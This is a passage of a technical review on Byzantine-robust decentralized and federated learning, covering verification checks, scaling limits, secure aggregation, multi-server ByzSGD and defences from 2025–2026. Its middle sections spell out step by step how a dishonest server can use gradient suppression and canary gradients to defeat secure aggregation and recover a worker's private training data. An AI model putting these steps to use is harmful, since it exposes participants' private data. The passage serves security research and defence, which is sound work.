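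Two further checks apply to the final gradients. The gradients should sum to nearly zero, because they sum to zero at the minimum of the average loss, and their mean squared length must not exceed δ, a known limit on data heterogeneity. An attacker can pass every check by behaving like an honest agent with unusual data within that limit. Bakshi and colleagues prove that no protocol with the same goal can prevent this.

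The extra communication grows with the square of the number of links but not with the size of the model. The test network has 92 links, and 92² is about 8,500, so the checks add little communication compared with exchanging a large model over many rounds.

VALID allows any number of attackers, as long as the honest agents remain connected to one another without them. This is possible because an alarm counts as success. A single attacker can therefore force an alarm in every run and waste all the training up to that point. The agents would then have to switch to a robust method anyway. The proof also requires strongly convex losses, which rules out most neural networks.

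Bakshi and colleagues tested a neural network with 20 agents and one attacker that added noise to its model. VALID's accuracy fell as the noise increased, while two robust methods were almost unaffected. Checks on the final gradients detected the attack, so this experiment did not depend on catching conflicting messages.

### How far does this scale?

| Method | Attackers allowed | Other main requirement | Largest test |
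|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Less than 1/3 | Every pair of agents can communicate | 13 agents |
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues | Less than 1/3 or 1/6 | Every pair of agents can communicate | 10 agents |
| Gorbunov and colleagues | Less than 1/2 | Public training data | 64 machines |
| Touat and colleagues | Less than 1/4 | Message deadlines | 11,850 agents, simulated without encryption |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Any number, if honest agents stay connected | Strongly convex loss | 20 agents |

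The number of messages each DFL-C agent handles per round grows with the square of the number of agents, so going from 13 agents to 100 would multiply it by about 60. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the method to be practical only for small networks.

They reply to concerns about delay by pointing out that consensus took little time compared with training. This is clearly true for their slowest hardware, Raspberry Pi computers, on which a round of training took one to four hours, so even a 30-second consensus would add less than 1%. But on machines with graphics processors, training took only 3 to 10 seconds. Consensus took tens of milliseconds for a small model and from seconds to tens of seconds for larger ones, so for a large model it could take longer than training. All these figures are for networks of at most 13 agents.

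Some of the delay comes from fast agents waiting for slow ones to finish training. DFL-C lets agents agree on a starting time for the next consensus session, so fast agents can do other work or save power until then. In simulations where training times varied by up to 50%, this saved each agent 16 to 20% of its time on average.

A limit such as "less than a third" also depends on the agents knowing who is taking part. If anyone can join under several names, one attacker can become a majority. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making newcomers compute many correct gradients before their work counts, so that an attacker's influence depends on its computing power, not on how many names it uses. They describe this as a heuristic, and like their other checks it relies on public data. Agents with private data, such as hospitals, would need another way to control who joins. For example, an organization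 could issue one key to each hospital.

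## What if the server sends different models to different workers?

In *federated learning*, the usual alternative to a peer-to-peer network, the agents are called workers and communicate only with a central server. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. In each round, the server sends every worker the current model, and each worker computes a gradient on its own data and returns it. The server then combines the gradients and updates the model.

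A worker can't equivocate when it reports only to the server. It can still lie about its gradient, but the lie affects a single model, which an honest server sends to everyone. Robust aggregation rules can therefore work whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. With 21 workers, that allows ten attackers, compared with six for the best possible gossip rule among 21 fully connected peers.

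But the guarantee weakens near that limit. With b Byzantine workers out of n, the rule's squared error can be up to κ times the honest gradients' mean squared distance from their average, and no rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). With 21 workers, this minimum is 0.67 for six attackers and 10 for ten attackers.

The server has a private link to every worker, and the workers have no links to one another. A dishonest server is therefore like the treacherous commander in the Byzantine generals problem, with lieutenants who can't compare their orders. Work on robust aggregation often rules this out by assuming an honest server, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) does.

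A dishonest server can use conflicting models to get at the workers' private data. It doesn't need them to ruin training, since it can write anything into the final model.

### What secure aggregation hides

Many systems use secure aggregation, which is meant to show the server only the sum of the workers' gradients, so that it can't reconstruct training data from individual gradients. In a widely used protocol by Bonawitz and co-authors, each pair of workers shares a secret from which both compute the same random number, called a mask. One worker adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

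Suppose three workers have gradients of 5, 2 and 4 for some parameter. The masks are 30 for workers 1 and 2, 70 for workers 1 and 3, and 10 for workers 2 and 3. The workers send:

- Worker 1: 5 + 30 + 70 = 105
- Worker 2: 2 − 30 + 10 = −18
- Worker 3: 4 − 70 − 10 = −76

The masks cancel in the sum, which is 11. The individual messages tell the server nothing, because it doesn't know the masks.

### Making the other gradients vanish

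*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can get around secure aggregation by giving workers different models. Its *gradient suppression* attack exploits ReLU, a function in many neural networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. If a layer's weights are all 0 and its biases are negative, ReLU makes the layer's output 0 for every input. Slightly changing the weights doesn't change that output, so their gradient is also 0, whatever the worker's data.

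To learn worker 3's gradient, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It sends worker 3 the real model.
2. It sends workers 1 and 2 a model with such "dead" layers.
3. All three workers train and mask their gradients as usual, but the gradients of workers 1 and 2 are 0.
4. The server adds up the messages. The masks cancel, and the sum is worker 3's gradient, 4.
5. It reconstructs worker 3's training examples from the gradient with existing methods.

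The attack works just as well with a million workers, because the suppressed gradients are all zero and add nothing to the sum. It takes one round per victim, and the server can run honest rounds in between. The only gradient it can't suppress is the one for the last layer's biases. These are a tiny share of the parameters, and the server can ignore them. Pasquini and colleagues show images they reconstructed from two datasets.

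In some systems, workers take several training steps and return whole models instead of gradients. A worker that receives a dead model returns it unchanged. The server sent that model, so it can subtract the copies from the sum.

Secure aggregation protects the workers' inputs on the assumption that an attacker can't influence them, but in federated learning the inputs depend on the model that the server sends. The attack therefore works without breaking the cryptography, and it would work even if a trusted third party computed the sum. The server has to equivocate, because sending everyone the dead model would make the sum zero, and sending everyone the real one would produce the ordinary sum.

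### Two parameters are enough

Workers 1 and 2 could easily notice that all their gradients are zero. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a less conspicuous attack, the *canary gradient*, which reveals whether the victim trained on a particular image.

The server trains part of the model so that one internal signal is positive only when the input is a particular image. It sends this version to the victim. The other workers get nearly the same model, but with the two parameters that control the signal set to 0, so their gradients for those parameters are always zero. If the sum of all workers' gradients for either parameter is not zero, the victim's batch probably contained the image. Workers are unlikely to notice, because gradients normally contain many zeros late in training.

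In tests on three sets of small images, the canary always detected the target image. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images, and above 96% in the worst case. Half the test batches contained the target, so 99% accuracy means a false alarm for about 2% of the batches without it. If only one batch in 100 contained the image, about two thirds of the alarms would be false. False alarms still give the server some information, because images that resemble the target tend to cause them.

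### Tying the masks to the model

Workers could refuse to take part when their gradient is zero. In the first attack, only the victim would then remain, and secure aggregation doesn't reveal a sum with so few participants. This doesn't help against the canary, which leaves almost all of the gradient intact.

Workers could also compare hashes of the models they received. They would have to sign the hashes, because the server relays their messages and could replace them. The comparison can take an extra round of communication, which is a problem for phones that may soon go offline.

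Pasquini and colleagues propose a fix that needs no extra round. Each pair of workers computes its mask from both the shared secret and the model received. Two workers with the same model get the same mask, which cancels as before. With different models, they get unrelated masks. Suppose worker 3's different model gives it masks of 25 and 90 instead of 70 and 10:

| | Worker 1 sends | Worker 2 sends | Worker 3 sends | Sum |
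|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 105 | −18 | −76 | 11 |
| Gradient suppression, ordinary masks | 100 | −20 | −76 | 4 |
| Gradient suppression, masks tied to the model | 100 | −20 | −111 | −31 |

The server can't extract worker 3's gradient from −31 because it doesn't know the leftover masks. Later authors describe a version that ties the masks to a hash of the model, which has the same effect.

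Both the signed hashes and the new masks require workers to get one another's public keys from a source other than the server, which could otherwise impersonate the other workers. Neither fix suits asynchronous federated learning, where the server deliberately combines updates from different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues call an efficient solution for such systems an open problem.

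Adding random noise to the updates is a weaker remedy. If the server is supposed to add the noise, a dishonest server can skip that step. If the workers add it, the model becomes less accurate, and any information the noisy sum reveals still comes from the victim alone.

### Attacks and fixes from 2025 and 2026

Model inconsistency is still a recognized threat. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends checking that all workers have the same model, and newer protocols check this in different ways.

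*Armadillo* (2025) presents a secure aggregation protocol without pairwise masks, so it can't tie them to the model. Instead, each worker sends a hash of its model to the decryptors, a group of participants who help recover the sum. The decryptors take a majority vote on the hashes and exclude any worker whose hash differs from the majority's. In the gradient suppression attack, that worker is the victim, so the decryptors leave out the update the server wants to learn.

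A server can also equivocate about who is taking part in a round. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers a server that sends different participant lists to different intermediate servers, which could expose individual workers' models. Workers detect this by comparing the lists they get from the intermediate servers.

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) divides the server's job among three servers, each with only part of the information about the update. All three rebuild the new model and compare hashes. If one server tampers with its part, at least one of the others can still rebuild the model correctly, so the hashes don't match.

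These checks don't help if the server sends every worker the same harmful model, because the hashes would match. *Aegis* (2026) addresses an attack in which the server sends all workers a model with added layers designed to capture their training data. Workers using this defence also train on synthetic data, which is meant to prevent the server from reconstructing their real data.

### Using several servers

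A dishonest server can also send every worker the same bad model, and checking that the models match won't catch this. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces the single server with several, some of which may be Byzantine. Workers send their gradients to all the servers, and the servers send their models to all the workers. Because each worker now sends to more than one recipient, workers can equivocate as well as servers.

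El-Mhamdi and colleagues avoid the cost of exact consensus by letting the honest servers' models differ slightly. In their algorithm, ByzSGD, each training step works like this:

1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker takes the median of every parameter over the first models to arrive, and computes a gradient at the resulting point.
3. It sends the gradient to every server.
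4. Each server combines the first gradients to arrive using minimum-diameter averaging, which keeps the ones closest together, and updates its model.

Suppose one of five servers is Byzantine, and the four honest ones hold 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 for some parameter. Each worker uses four models, because the fifth may never arrive. If worker A receives 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and a false 100, its median is 1.5, the midpoint of the middle two. If worker B receives 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and a false −100, its median is 1.1. Both medians are within the honest range, even though the Byzantine server sent the workers very different values.

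### Why honest servers drift apart

Servers that receive the same gradients make the same update, but without deadlines, different gradients may reach different servers first. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), which became part of the ByzSGD work, points out that a Byzantine worker can also send each server a different gradient.

For example, three honest workers send gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a Byzantine worker sends 0.85 to server X and 1.15 to server Z. Each server averages the three numbers that are closest together. X keeps 0.85, 0.9 and 1.0 and gets 0.92, while Z keeps 1.0, 1.1 and 1.15 and gets 1.08. Both accept a false gradient and discard an honest one. With a learning rate of 0.1, their models move about 0.017 further apart, and the Byzantine worker can repeat this in the next step.

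To undo this drift, the servers periodically send their models to one another, and each takes the median of every parameter. They did so every 333 steps in the experiments.

A Byzantine server can interfere here by sending different values to different servers. Suppose two honest servers hold 0 and two hold 1, and each takes the median of its own value, two from other honest servers and one from the Byzantine server. If each happens to receive one 0 and one 1 from the other honest servers, the Byzantine server can send 0 to those at 0 and 1 to those at 1, and none of them will move. If it had to send all four the same number, the gap between the two groups would halve, whatever the number was.

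The attack fails if the right messages arrive first. If each server's three honest values are two 0s and a 1, no honest server can end up above 0.5. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that for every parameter, some pattern of arrivals reduces the range of honest values by at least a quarter, and that no pattern increases it. They assume that every pattern has some chance of occurring, so the servers move closer together on average. An attacker that also controlled the delays would violate this assumption. The learning rate must also shrink towards zero, so that new drift eventually becomes negligible.

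ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f Byzantine ones, because each server needs 2f + 2 models and up to f may never arrive. With 2f + 1 models, the median would stay within the honest range, but the proof that the servers move closer together requires one more. ByzSGD also needs at least 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers, or 2f + 1 if messages have deadlines. Without deadlines, tolerating one Byzantine server and one Byzantine worker therefore takes at least five servers and four workers.

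With deadlines, each worker can also save traffic by requesting a model from just one server in most steps. The worker uses its own last gradient to predict the next model, then checks that the model it receives is close enough to the prediction. It also checks that its gradient has changed by a plausible amount for the distance the model has moved. If either check fails, the worker asks the next server.

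### What ByzSGD costs

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD with up to 20 workers and six servers and compared it with ordinary training in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library. Without attackers, TensorFlow took 268 seconds to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. ByzSGD's final accuracy was about 5% lower.

The overhead per update varied more, from 24 to 176% with deadlines and from 28 to 220% without them. Deadlines increased the number of updates per second by up to 70%, and the increase was greatest for large models.

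Byzantine workers did more damage than the Byzantine server in these tests. When eight of 20 workers used the A Little Is Enough attack, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. The honest gradients varied more than the proof allows, so the guarantee didn't apply. With one Byzantine server, training still reached high accuracy under each of four attacks, in which the server reversed the sign of its model's weights, replaced them with random numbers, multiplied them by numbers close to 1, or set 10% of them to zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't say that the server sent different models to different workers in any of these attacks, so only the proof supports the claim that ByzSGD tolerates a server that does.

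They suggest that a hospital or bank could use such a system to train a model across its branches. But the proof, like those for ByRDiE and BRIDGE, assumes that all workers' data come from the same distribution.

Using more servers also doesn't protect privacy. Every server in ByzSGD sees each worker's individual gradient, so a single dishonest server directly receives what the gradient suppression attack was designed to extract. Ordinary secure aggregation can't hide the gradients here, because it reveals only their sum, and minimum-diameter averaging has to compare individual gradients.
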